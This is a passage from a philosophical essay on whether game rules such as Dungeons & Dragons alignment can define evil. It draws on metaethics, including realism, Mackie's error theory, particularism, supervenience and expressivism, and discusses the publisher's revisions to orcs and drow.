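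Cole's argument is stronger against calling people evil than against calling acts evil. A historian can call a massacre evil and still look for its causes in poverty, fear and propaganda. The danger he describes also comes largely from the belief that evil people cannot change, which Calder's account does not require.

Cole thinks the evil person is a mythological figure with a set role in a story and only the motives the plot requires. That is a fair description of many monsters in games. A game world can contain the beings he thinks the real world lacks, so the complaint that evil presupposes demons doesn't apply there. His worry about cruelty is harder to dismiss, because it concerns habits of thought that players might bring to the game or take away from it.

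### Creatures that are evil by nature

The fifth-edition *Alignment* rules give different creatures different amounts of choice. Humans, elves and dwarves can choose between good and evil because, according to myth, the good gods gave them free will. Evil gods made other peoples to serve them, with "strong inborn tendencies" that match their makers' natures. Most orcs are therefore inclined toward evil, and an orc that chooses good struggles against its inclinations all its life. Devils do not choose their alignment, because they are lawful evil in their essence.

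An old objection to these rules is that only a morally responsible being can do evil, and a being that cannot choose otherwise is not responsible. A devil cannot choose otherwise, so it is dangerous like a rattlesnake but not morally evil.

The first premise is secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as universally accepted, and gives rattlesnakes and hurricanes as examples of things that cause great harm but do no evil. The premise about devils is less secure. The rules say that a devil which ceased to be lawful evil would cease to be a devil, but this doesn't show that devils can't change. A bachelor who marries ceases to be a bachelor, and bachelors can marry. The statement that devils do not choose their alignment supports the premise better, though a devil with no choice about its character might still be able to choose whether to spare a particular prisoner.

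A more ambitious reply is to reject the second premise. Perhaps a creature is responsible if it understands what it is doing and acts on its own desires. Nobody deceives or coerces the devil, and it approves of its own cruelty. Calder's example of John shows why approval might matter. John was born with a tendency to feel pleasure at other people's pain, and the tendency horrifies him. He deserves pity, but the devil may not, because it feels no such horror.

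Susan Wolf's example of JoJo is a problem for this reply. JoJo is the son of a brutal dictator and was raised to share his father's values. When he tortures innocent people, he does what he wants and approves of it. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to judge that torture is wrong. A devil's nature might also leave it unable to judge this.

Whether a devil is responsible for its acts depends partly on what it can know. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about psychopaths. Some think nobody can truly believe an act is wrong and be completely indifferent to its wrongness. Others think moral knowledge takes only intellect, so a psychopath can know that murder is wrong and not care. On this second view, a clever devil has the knowledge that responsibility requires, while on the first it may know only that other creatures disapprove of what it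 does.

The rules appear to make alignment depend on the ability to reason, since devils have an alignment and sharks, like other unreasoning animals, do not. But according to the rules, the good gods also believe that "good without free will is slavery". Celestials, the devils' heavenly counterparts, are good in their essence, so by the gods' standard their goodness looks like slavery.

Orcs are a different case because they can resist their inclinations. Kant thought that all human beings have an ineradicable tendency to put self-interest before morality, and that they are responsible for it. Richard Bernstein objects that nobody can be responsible for an innate tendency that they can never remove. The objection seems right about the tendency, but a person might still be responsible for giving in to it. On that view, an orc does evil when it murders a traveller, though the god who made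 it deserves some of the blame. An orc that lives decently arguably deserves more credit than a human who finds decency easy. The label "chaotic evil" for orcs would then be a prediction about how most orcs will behave, and would not make any individual orc guilty.

A referee can also keep calling devils evil in the broad sense in which a plague is evil. The party may fight a devil as it would fight a plague, but blaming or punishing the devil would make no sense. The rules for spells and divine powers could stay the same, since those spells and powers act only on Evil.

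### Orcs and drow since 2020

The publisher, Wizards of the Coast, has since stopped treating orcs and drow, dark-skinned elves who live underground, as born evil. In *Diversity and Dungeons & Dragons*, a statement issued on 17 June 2020, it admitted that the game had characterised both as monstrous and evil in terms "painfully reminiscent" of how real ethnic groups have been denigrated. It promised that future books would show all the game's peoples to be "as free as humans to decide who they are and what they do". Two books, *Eberron: Rising from the Last War* and *Explorer's Guide to Wildemount*, had already presented orcs and drow in this way.

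In *Dungeons, Dragons, and Du Bois' Race Problem* (2020), the philosopher A. G. Holdier welcomes the change. He quotes the existing handbook's description of the drow as "depraved" and its advice to players that evil impulses would always lurk within a half-orc. He reports that critics thought the revision unnecessary, either because it would do little to prevent actual racism or because the game's portrayal of orcs was not racist. Holdier argues that anyone who accepts racial essentialism, even in a fiction, must assume that it is not inherently unethical. He does not claim that players who kill orcs will mistreat people.

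That argument seems too strong. Readers can accept for the length of a story that a people is born wicked without thinking that this could be true of any real people, or that saying so would be harmless. Wizards of the Coast relied on the narrower reason that the game's descriptions resemble what racists have said about real groups. This is a reason to object to the descriptions of orcs and drow, but not to every story about devils.

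The revision also affects the argument about responsibility. The old orcs' inborn tendencies made them more dangerous but partly excused what they did. An orc as free as a human has no such excuse, so the new rules make it easier to call a murderous orc evil, although they no longer imply that most orcs are.

The publisher next changed the meaning of "humanoid", one of the creature types in the rules. Bell of Lost Souls' *D&D* reported that the word would now apply only to creatures that are humanlike in their "moral and cultural range", and that some former humanoids would become fey or monstrosities. This separates creatures with a human range of choices from the rest, but leaves open whether a monstrosity with a narrower range is evil or merely dangerous.

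The 2025 *Monster Manual* has no entries for orcs or drow. The 2014 edition described orc culture and gave three sets of game statistics for orcs. Referees can now use any of 45 general humanoid entries, such as the assassin or the gladiator, and make that character an orc. Christian Hoffer of EN World described the change as largely a deliberate design choice to give referees more variety, rather than an attempt to rid the game of evil peoples. According to GamesRadar's *D&D community wrestles over lack of orc and drow stat blocks*, the book has a table for converting the general entries and lets referees give the resulting creatures any alignment.

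Some critics sympathised with the aim. Alphastream (2025), in *An Alternative to Removing Orcs and Drow from D&D's Monster Manual*, called it admirable but wanted a better way to pursue it. A contributor to the forum thread *Drow & Orcs Removed from the Monster Manual* complained that the removal bypassed the problem. Many older adventures rely on orcs and drow having particular abilities, such as the drow's poison, which a general entry lacks. The same writer preferred two rival games that separate a people's ancestry from its culture.

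Others suspected a commercial motive. One reader of D&D Beyond's *Updates in the Monster Manual (2025)* (2025) guessed that the publisher was saving the drow for another book. The same reader later reported that the designer Jeremy Crawford had said their statistics were coming.

The forum critic has a point, because Wizards of the Coast promised in 2020 to portray orcs as complex people, and a general assassin entry doesn't portray orcs at all. But the entry does make the moral label easier to defend, since an orc assassin, if evil, is now evil for murdering people for money.

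### Pursuing evil as evil

Some villains seem to want evil because it is evil. According to a thesis that goes back to Socrates and Plato, known as the guise of the good, nobody can do this, because people act only for what appears to them good, or at least less bad than the alternatives. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend the thesis with the example of a thief who grabs a purse. They find it almost incomprehensible that he could do so without approving of the act at that moment, perhaps because he thinks the owner can spare the money. They compare a thief who lacked any such approval to a man who puts every green book he can find on his roof and can give no reason for it. Most people would think that man was mad or joking.

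Augustine confessed that he once stole some pears purely for the sake of doing wrong. Kant thought that only a devil, not a human being, could have such a motive. Taliaferro and Knuths consider a harder case, a man who wants to end all human life and says only that he loves death. They suggest that he may think life is not worth living or may want revenge on life itself. If neither is true, they would look for something like brain damage.

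These suggestions make the man easier to understand, but they weaken the thesis. If its defenders can always supply a good that the person never mentioned, it is hard to see what would count against the thesis. The defenders also allow that an alcoholic may drink because he has lost control of himself, which is plausible but limits the thesis to acts that people control.

The historical evidence supports them, at least about motives. Card found no sign that history's worst killers acted for the sake of being evil, and she redefined "diabolical" evil as doing one evil for the sake of another. Even Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good", arguably fits the thesis, since he has to make evil his good before he can pursue it.

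Distinguishing Evil from evil resolves much of the puzzle in a game. A priest who believes that the strong ought to rule can serve the gods of Evil and think it good to do so, just as a soldier can join an army whose cause he thinks is right. A neutral evil bandit can act from self-interest alone. A designer who wants a creature that loves wrongdoing for its own sake can still follow Kant and make it a devil.

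Taliaferro and Knuths combine the thesis with moral realism, so they can say that a society is mistaken if it thinks slavery is good. But the thesis itself is about how things appear to the person who acts, so an error theorist could accept it and add that the appearance is always false.

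## If there are objective moral facts, can evil be defined in advance?

A player who dislikes the idea that Evil is only the designer's opinion may answer that some things really are evil, and that a rulebook can therefore list them. Suppose robust realism is true, so that some acts and creatures are evil whatever anyone thinks of them. The player's argument would then run as follows:

1. There are objective facts about what is evil.
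2. A definition written in advance can capture those facts.
3. The author of the system has written such a definition.
4. So the system's verdicts are true.

The conclusion also depends on the referee getting the ordinary facts right, such as whether the goblin took part in a raid. Even if the referee does, moral realism is only the view that moral facts exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral realism, realists agree that some moral claims are true but disagree about which ones. A realist could therefore think a rulebook's entire account of evil is mistaken, just as a census can miscount the population of Lagos even though there is a fact about how many people live there.

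### Definitions and open questions

G. E. Moore's open question argument is the classic reason for doubting that a definition can capture moral facts. Suppose an alignment system defined evil as "causing suffering for one's own profit". Someone could agree that a slave trader did that and still sensibly ask whether he had done evil. Moore thought the question would stay open for any natural property, so he concluded that moral words refer to "non-natural" properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, he later admitted that his early attempts to say what "non-natural" meant were untenable.

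The third-edition rules partly avoid the problem, since whether destroying innocent life for fun is evil hardly seems an open question. But they rely on the moral word "innocent", and a goblin that cooked for raiders and never fought may or may not be innocent. Using moral terms therefore leaves part of the verdict to the referee, but a designer who defines evil in purely natural terms faces Moore's question.

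Naturalists reply that water was H2O even while people could still wonder whether it was. Evil might likewise be a natural property, perhaps a pattern of serious and intended harm, even though a thoughtful person can wonder whether it is. Other naturalists think an analysis of the word's meaning could still succeed, because a correct analysis need not be obvious to people who use the word well. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the argument's most influential defenders now point to the role of moral concepts in deciding what to do, which naturalists find hard to explain.

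The comparison with water supports moral realism more than it supports defining evil in a rulebook. Nobody could have learned the composition of water by reflecting on the word, and people who defined water as one of the basic elements were wrong. If evil is like water, a definition of evil in a 1978 rulebook is a hypothesis. It may be a good one, but printing it in the rulebook does not make it correct.

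Non-naturalists are not much better placed. Like Moore, they can believe in general moral rules, since a rule can hold in every case without giving the meaning of a word, but somebody still has to find the rule.

### Two worlds with the same word

The comparison with water also has a well-known problem. Its defenders often hold a causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever regulates its use. If the clear liquid in another planet's lakes were a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O, the inhabitants' word "water" would refer to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth said "this isn't water" and a local said "yes, it is", they could both be right, because they would be talking about different substances.

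Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that moral words do not work this way. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* retells their thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, with two realms from a video game. The thought experiment involves a people very like us, who use "right" and "good" to reason about well-being, give their conclusions special weight and usually act on them. In the example, we judge acts mainly by their results, while they give more importance to duties that hold whatever the results. On the causal theory, the two peoples' moral words refer to different properties, so a traveller who argued with a local about whether an act was right would be making the same mistake as the visitor who argued about water. Horgan and Timmons find this unbelievable, because the traveller and the local seem to disagree about what is right.

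The same thing can happen between game worlds. In a world called Harrow, "evil" tracks causing great suffering, while in another, Senn, it tracks breaking oaths and using people as tools. Suppose a knight breaks an oath to her lord in order to save a village from massacre. The priests of Harrow say she did nothing evil, but the priests of Senn say she did. In each world, the result of the spell that detects Evil matches the priests' judgment.

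If "Evil" is only the name of a property in each set of rules, there is no conflict, and both spells work perfectly. But if the two designers meant to describe evil itself, and moral truth is not relative, they cannot both be right about the knight. The spells are equally reliable, so their reliability doesn't help to decide which designer is right. A definition can therefore fit every case in its own world and still be wrong about what evil is.

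Naturalists have answered Horgan and Timmons in several ways. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), some critics advise realists to accept that the two peoples only seem to disagree. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that Richard Boyd's naturalist theory, Horgan and Timmons's original target, was never vulnerable, because it adds a condition on reference that concerns knowledge. Elliott and Isserow accept that the words may differ in meaning but deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. In their example, one person thinks there are weighty reasons to give to charity, beyond self-interest, and the other does not. The two really disagree, even if each has said something true in his or her own language.

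The third answer seems most useful for the priests. They disagree about whether the knight had better reason to keep her oath or to save the village, and a dictionary would not end the argument. It could if Senn's "evil" meant only "on the side that lost the last war". Elliott and Isserow make a similar point about a people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise. Nobody would think they had an unusual view of morality.

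None of these answers settles which vocabulary a visitor who has mastered both should consult when she has to act. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises this question about Moral Twin Earth itself.

### Rules that run out

Jonathan Dancy has a different reason to doubt that a definition written in advance could capture the moral facts. He is a particularist, meaning he thinks morality does not depend on principles. His main argument starts from what he calls holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all.

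According to holism, whether a fact counts as a reason depends on the circumstances. A goblin's surrender is normally a reason to spare it, but not if the goblin surrendered only to get within reach of the party's sleeping wizard. Particularists would say that the trick has defeated the reason rather than outweighed it. Other circumstances can strengthen or weaken a reason, or must be present before it counts. If circumstances can affect reasons in unlimited ways, no finite list of evil acts will match the moral facts, and a designer who adds an exception for false surrenders will soon need another.

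Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that holism doesn't rule out a pattern. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Happiness then counts in some cases and not others, but a single principle determines which. A rulebook could copy this by protecting only creatures that surrender sincerely. Dancy answers that if principles did fit the facts, it would be a "cosmic accident". But if evil were identical to some natural property, a rule linking the two would be no more accidental than the rule that water contains hydrogen.

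Another objection comes from Selim Berker, who thinks particularists must deny that any finite formula determines how the reasons in a case add up to a verdict. But a reason is supposed to be something that counts for or against an act, and without such a formula it becomes hard to say what "counting" means.

Some considerations also look much less variable than a funny remark. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Rebecca Stangl argues that virtues can count for or against an act, but vices always count against it. On her view, mercy can make an act worse if it lets a murderer escape justice, but cruelty never makes an act better. If Stangl is right, a designer should find it easier to write rules about Evil than about Good.

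So Dancy's argument does not show that rules for evil are impossible, but most of the principles that survive it are too weak to produce verdicts by themselves. In 1930, W. D. Ross listed kinds of conduct that always have some moral claim on us, such as acts of gratitude, but he did not try to write exceptionless rules for resolving conflicts between those claims. Richard Holton thinks that a sound principle contains a hidden clause, "and that's it". On this view, killing a captive is wrong if nothing else in the case overrides the principle against it, so the referee still has to judge whether anything does.

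A true moral principle might also be useless during a game. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but does not help anyone choose a share. If evil depended on all the consequences of an act, including those a century later, a referee could not apply that standard while players waited for a ruling. A rulebook needs to provide a guide, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

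Dancy would deny that people need even that much. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes him as saying that we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances" without principles to tell us what they will do. This is less convincing for a game. The paladin's player wants to know beforehand what will make her character lose her powers, and a sensitive referee whose judgement she doesn't share may surprise her. Fairness to the players is therefore a good reason to publish rules about Evil even if particularism is true, but it doesn't show that the rules are accurate.

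### Treating like cases alike

A designer who doesn't know which verdicts are true can still test a set of them against supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates this with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement that was otherwise identical, including the amount, the method, the customers' trust and all the consequences, would also have to be wrong.

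One version of the principle concerns judgements. Anyone who believes two cases are alike in every other respect but judges them morally different has made a mistake. An expressivist can accept this as readily as a realist, because it does not imply that there are moral facts.

Suppose the party finds two captives in the abandoned camp, a goblin and a human. Neither carries anything stolen, nobody recognises either of them, and the party is equally afraid to release them. The thief kills both. The referee rules that killing the human was evil and that killing the goblin was not. These verdicts pass the test because the victims belong to different species. But the referee now has to say that species made the difference and rule the same way in other cases where only species differs.

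Now suppose that both captives are goblins with the same upbringing, deeds and desires. The referee took their statistics from different editions, so one is neutral evil and the other chaotic neutral. It can't be acceptable to kill the first but evil to kill the second, because only their labels differ, and a label is supposed to reflect some fact about the goblin.

The referee could defend the ruling by saying that the labels record a difference between the goblins, such as a stain on one goblin's soul. Supernatural differences count if the world contains them, which is partly why philosophers hesitate to say that morality supervenes on *natural* facts alone. Differences in history also count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a forgery that matches an El Greco molecule for molecule, though El Greco did not paint it. Similarly, two goblins could be physically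 identical even if only one of them had burned a farm.

Passing the test proves little, however, because the difference it requires need not be morally relevant. A system in which killing prisoners was evil except on Tuesdays would pass, and so would an enormous table that listed a separate verdict for every possible case. Generalists and particularists agree that such a table would not be a moral principle, since it would be full of irrelevant details and would explain nothing.

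Weak supervenience requires consistency only within each world, so causing suffering could be what makes acts evil in Harrow while breaking oaths is what makes them evil in Senn. Strong supervenience also requires consistency across worlds. If the knight's act and all its circumstances are the same in both worlds, it is evil in both or in neither. Many philosophers prefer the strong version because they cannot accept that basic moral principles just happen to vary. Henry Sidgwick thought that we have to put up with an arbitrary element in physical facts but not in right and wrong. A realist designer who wants the two worlds to have different moral rules should therefore find a difference in their ordinary facts, such as a plague that follows every broken oath in Senn.

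Supervenience causes trouble for realists too. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, argue that any such connection between two sets of properties needs an explanation. They think philosophers can explain why mental differences require physical ones, but that nobody can do the same for objective moral properties. In Simon Blackburn's version of the challenge, no natural description of an act entails, by its meaning alone, that the act is evil. We can conceive of an act of that description being evil, or of one not being evil, but not of a world that contains both. If evil is a property in its own right, it is puzzling that the two cannot occur together. Some realists answer that the puzzle reflects only how little our concepts reveal about the world. Naturalists can add that if evil *is* a natural property, two acts with all the same natural properties could hardly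 differ in it.

### Keeping the category open to correction

Even if a good definition of evil is possible, a rulebook's author still has to find it, and classing goblins as Evil is no evidence that the author has. David Hume pointed out that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless at least one premise is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral realism applies this to norms that are in force and to the commands of a powerful being, so the author could not justify the classification by adding that one of the game's gods had approved it.

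Many realists think that people can learn moral truths much as scientists learn other truths. They begin with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. A designer could do this with the captive goblin. If the definition implies that killing it is fine, but killing it seems plainly wrong, either the definition needs changing or the reaction is a prejudice. This method can justify a definition, but only provisionally.

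Sharon Street's evolutionary argument gives a reason for extra caution. If natural selection shaped moral beliefs because they helped people survive, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match objective moral facts too. David Enoch replies that it would be no coincidence if cooperation and social bonds, which helped people survive, are also objectively valuable. His reply is a reasonable defence of the belief that treachery is bad. It gives less support to the belief that a neighbouring tribe is wicked, which might have helped a group survive whether or not it was true. That belief is uncomfortably close to what the older rulebooks assume about goblins.

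A realist category must therefore allow for the discovery that it was wrong. The usual example is the whale. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (Laporte) describes and rejects the standard view that people who called whales fish were mistaken and scientists corrected them. A New York trial of 1818, discussed in *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020), complicates this account. An inspector of fish oil demanded his fee for three casks of whale oil, and the merchant refused to pay because whales are not fish. A distinguished naturalist testified for the merchant, but the jury decided for the inspector in fifteen minutes. The jurors used "fish" for creatures of the sea, as many people then did, and did not deny that whales are mammals.

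Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that nobody discovered that whales are not fish. No single biological group corresponds to the ordinary word "fish", since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. Children could have learned that whales are mammalian fish. Instead, people stopped calling whales fish, partly out of misplaced deference to science. Laporte thinks something similar happens even with chemical kinds. When research turns up several things that an old word might refer to, scientists choose one and so refine the word's meaning.

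The word "dead" is a better model for the realist. As Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña point out, doctors once pronounced people dead who were in a deep trance and would have revived. The doctors were following the best criteria of their time, but they were wrong because they meant to pick out the real and irreversible end of life. By contrast, cooks and botanists each have a legitimate use of the word "fruit", and neither group has to adopt the other's. In 1893 the US Supreme Court upheld a duty on tomatoes as vegetables, although everyone involved accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit.

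A robust realist has to treat evil, like death, as a matter of fact that people can get wrong. If slavery is evil, then people who sincerely thought it harmless were wrong even when their whole society agreed with them. We may still have to choose whether the word "evil" covers reckless harm as well as intended harm, but choosing the narrower meaning would not make recklessness any less wrong. A game can still use "Evil" with a capital letter for whatever its rules pick out, much as cooks use "fruit" without following botany, and no moral discovery will show that the usage is mistaken. But then calling a goblin Evil in the rulebook does not by itself report a moral fact.

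Suppose a referee has ruled for months that killing captive goblins is not evil, and then decides that the definition behind those rulings was wrong. If there are objective facts about evil, and the referee is now right about them, the killings were evil from the start, including those in which a paladin took part. The referee may let the paladin keep her powers, because she acted in good faith and changing the rules on her now would be unfair, but cannot make the killings not evil. Under moral realism, a definition of evil can be right or wrong, so whoever writes the rules does not have the final say.

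## If there are no objective moral facts, can a system still say what is evil?

If there are no objective moral facts, a rulebook's definition of evil cannot get them wrong, but a referee who calls a vampire Evil may still be doing more than stating a preference. J. L. Mackie, perhaps the best-known opponent of objective morality, begins *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the sentence "There are no objective values". A few pages later, he accepts that some verdicts are plainly true or false because people have agreed on a standard for making them.

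### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie's argument from disagreement is about where moral beliefs come from. His example is monogamy, which some societies approve of and others do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, he asked whether one society could plausibly have access to the moral facts about marriage while another lacked it. He thought it much more likely that monogamy had developed in only one of them, for ordinary historical reasons, and that approval had followed. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* quotes him as saying that the realist has to treat most moral codes as "seriously inadequate and badly distorted" perceptions of objective values. Scientists disagree too, but usually because their evidence is incomplete, and it is hard to say what evidence about marriage a polygamous society has missed.

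Realists usually reply that moral disputes often depend on ordinary facts. Two societies might both think that children need security, but arrange marriage differently because one has lost most of its young men in a war. Mackie answered that people seldom reach moral views by applying a general principle this way, and that more often a practice simply strikes them as right or wrong. His explanation fits marriage customs better than cruelty, since few if any societies have approved of tormenting their own members for amusement. For goblins, the relevant question is whether outsiders deserve the same protection, and societies have disagreed much more about that.

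Mackie put more weight on what he called the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. He argued that if there were objective values, they would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. He illustrated this with Plato, who thought that anyone who understands that a thing is good is drawn to pursue it by that understanding, and with Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that a requirement to act in a particular way could be part of a situation itself. On Clarke's view, a requirement to spare the captive goblin would be as much a part of the situation in the camp as the ropes, and it would hold whatever the adventurers wanted.

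Some demands apply only to people who care about their purpose. "Go to bed now" has no force for someone who does not want to be rested, but "Don't murder children" still applies to a murderer who enjoys it. Mackie accepted that human institutions such as promising can produce unconditional demands of this kind, but he denied that any of them hold independently of all institutions.

A realist can answer that morality does not involve such independent demands, or that there is nothing strange about them. Numbers are also peculiar, yet few people reject arithmetic. Mackie thought philosophers could account for numbers without positing anything mysterious, but he left the details out of the book, so the reply still has some force. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, takes both of Mackie's arguments as a challenge to study the resources of ethical thinking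 more closely.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that it matters whether objective values exist. Vinten, in *Mackie's Error Theory*, quotes Hare's thought experiment about two worlds, one with objective values and one without. The people in both worlds care about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied that in the first world something "backs up and validates" some of these concerns. He seems right that this is a difference, but it would not affect a game. A designer could publish the same rulebook in both worlds, and referees would apply it to the same creatures with the same results.

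### Apples, sheepdogs and vampires

Mackie recognised that his denial of objective values could mislead people into thinking that no evaluation is ever true. Berker (2019) reports in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie allowed for objective evaluations "in relation to agreed or assumed standards", and mentioned the grading of apples and the prizes at sheepdog trials. People choose the grading standard, but if it requires unblemished skin for the top grade, a bruised apple does not qualify. An inspector who gives it that grade has made a mistake, regardless of how the inspector feels about apples.

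The same reasoning applies to the vampire. Suppose that the rules count a creature as Evil if it destroys innocent life for fun or profit, and that this vampire kills villagers for fun. "This vampire is Evil" is then true under the rules, and a referee who files it under Good has misapplied them. An error theorist can accept all this while insisting that nothing, the vampire included, is evil. (How an invented vampire can have killed anyone is a question about truth in stories.)

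Mackie's account of the word "good" helps explain how both claims can be true. According to *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* (Lossau, 2022), Mackie thought that to call something good is to say that it satisfies requirements of the relevant kind. A good kitchen knife, for example, meets the requirements that cooks have of knives. Moral uses of "good" ordinarily also imply that the requirements belong to the nature of things and would hold even if nobody had made them. Mackie thought this further claim was false.

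Philosophers disagree about how much of ordinary morality Mackie meant to reject. The usual reading is that he was an error theorist in the current sense, someone who thinks that no moral claim is true. Berker argues that Mackie rejected only the claim to objectivity and thought that moral values exist but depend on human concerns. He counts forty-six places in Mackie's chapter where Mackie denies that there are *objective* values and none where he denies that there are moral values. Later in the book, Mackie defends his own moral views on the ground that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made". Lossau agrees that the usual reading goes too far but thinks that Mackie left the matter open. Mackie also wrote that the claim to objectivity is part of the "basic, conventional meanings" of moral words, which suggests that a sentence that includes this claim would be false.

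A designer does not have to decide which reading of Mackie is right, because on every reading he accepts that apples and sheepdogs can be judged against set standards. If a game defines Evil by its rules and claims nothing more for it, it keeps the part of the word's meaning that Mackie accepts.

Error theory gives the thief no moral permission to kill the captive goblin. An error theorist agrees that the killing is not evil, because she thinks nothing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says in conversation that an act is not wrong implies that it is permissible, but an error theorist thinks that no act is morally permissible either. The theory also doesn't exempt the thief from the game's rules, under which the killing may still be Evil and make the paladin lose her powers.

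### Checkmate and its limits

Chess is the usual example of rules creating facts. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. Some rules summarise experience, such as the advice to look both ways before crossing the street. People crossed streets before anyone gave that advice, and they can sensibly ignore it on a closed road. The rules of a practice, by contrast, must exist before anyone can perform the actions they define. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain this with Rawls's example of baseball. Nobody could steal a base before the game was invented, although people could already throw a ball and hit it with a stick.

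Suppose a player admits that her vampire meets the definition of Evil but asks the referee to waive it because he is charming. Like a batter who asks for a fourth strike, she has either misunderstood the rules or wants to play a different game. If she thinks the category is too crude, she can propose a better one to the group, but her complaint does not show that the vampire falls outside the current one. Unlike an umpire, a referee in Dungeons & Dragons has the authority to change the rules. But a referee who uses that authority has changed what counts as Evil, and should apply the same change to the other players' vampires.

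John Searle called rules that create what they govern "constitutive". Placani gives Searle's formula for them as "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for example, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer counts as checkmate. Regulative rules have the form "Do X" or "If C do X", and govern behaviour that could exist without them. A law against killing is regulative, as TheCollector's *Understanding John Searle's Construction of Social Reality* points out, because people could kill before there was any law. The paladin's code combines a constitutive rule that certain killings count as Evil acts with a regulative rule that she must not commit them.

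Joseph Raz objected that the distinction is less sharp than it looks, since even an ordinary prohibition creates something new, the offence of breaking it. But this doesn't undermine Searle's main point that a statement can be true because of a rule people made up, as "that's checkmate" is.

The comparison with checkmate fails in one important respect. "Checkmate" has no meaning outside chess, except in metaphors borrowed from it, so a player who has learned the rule knows all there is to know about checkmate and cannot sensibly ask whether a trapped king is *really* in it. But people were using the word "evil" long before 1974, and players bring its ordinary meaning into the game.

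Game designers rely on the ordinary meaning of "evil". Suppose a publisher replaced "Evil" with "Purple" throughout the rules. Every spell would work as before, and the same creatures would be vulnerable to the same swords. But a player who read that her character was Purple would have little idea how to play him, and a referee would have no basis for deciding cases that the definition did not cover. Chess would not have had these problems if checkmate had been called "purple" from the start.

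The ordinary meaning of "evil" also makes it easy to draw a bad inference. The rules make it true that the goblin is Evil in the game's sense. The thief takes this to mean that the goblin is evil in the ordinary sense, which the rules cannot make true, and concludes that it deserves to die. Chess players don't draw this kind of conclusion about a checkmated king, because "checkmated" has no moral meaning.

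### Condemning in advance

Expressivists think the word "evil" mainly expresses condemnation, which "checkmate" does not. A player who sincerely calls the vampire evil is condemning him and inviting the others to do the same. On this view, fixing evil in advance amounts to agreeing on what to condemn. The agreement is useful because a group that has settled its attitude to murderers does not have to stop and argue when a vampire attacks the village.

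The group can change its policy, but nobody can change another person's attitudes by rewriting a rulebook. If the book calls goblins Evil and the players feel no hostility towards them, players who use the label are no longer expressing anything they think. Hare observed that people sometimes use a moral word in inverted commas, to mean only what others call by that name, and these players would be using "Evil" that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people readily defer to experts about plate tectonics but are uncomfortable when someone defers to an expert about right and wrong. Expressivism can also explain why taking moral views from a book seems odd, since a player who calls goblins evil only because the rulebook does has not condemned them herself.

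The most serious objection is still the one about conditional sentences that troubled Ayer's early version. Many conditionals in a rulebook cause no trouble. "If the creature is Evil, the sword burns it" uses the word in inverted commas, because the sword responds only to what the rules count as Evil. The paladin's moral reasoning is harder to explain. She thinks that if killing the captive is evil, then ordering the thief to kill it is evil too. She thinks killing it is evil, so she concludes that she must not give the order. Her argument is valid only if "evil" means the same thing throughout, but in the "if" clause she is not condemning the killing.

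Simon Blackburn has spent much of his career on this problem. He calls his project quasi-realism because he starts with attitudes and tries to earn the right to speak of moral truth. In his early account, the paladin's conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. She disapproves of anyone who condemns the killing but does not condemn the order. If she then condemned the killing but not the order, her own attitudes would clash. Critics replied that this would be a moral fault, whereas accepting the premises and denying the conclusion is a mistake in logic. Blackburn revised the account in response, and philosophers still disagree about whether any version succeeds.

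Blackburn's account of truth is easier to accept. On his account, to say it is true that torture is evil is just to condemn torture again, and to say that torture would be evil even if everyone approved of it is to condemn torture in that imagined situation too. An expressivist can therefore tell a group that its definition of Evil is wrong, even if every member is happy with it. One objection is that quasi-realism has turned into realism, since its defenders end up saying everything that realists say. James Dreier answers that the two views still explain moral judgement differently. Realists mention moral facts when they explain what a person is thinking when she judges that torture is evil, while quasi-realists mention only attitudes. This seems a real difference, but no one would notice it during a game.

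### What the table would agree to

Constructivists think evil should be defined by whatever the right procedure would produce. Roderick Firth's version appeals to an ideal observer who knows everything and has no personal stake. Ronald Milo's appeals to what an idealised group of rational people would choose when making a contract. Rawls, in his later work on justice, imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", so that nobody could favour himself.

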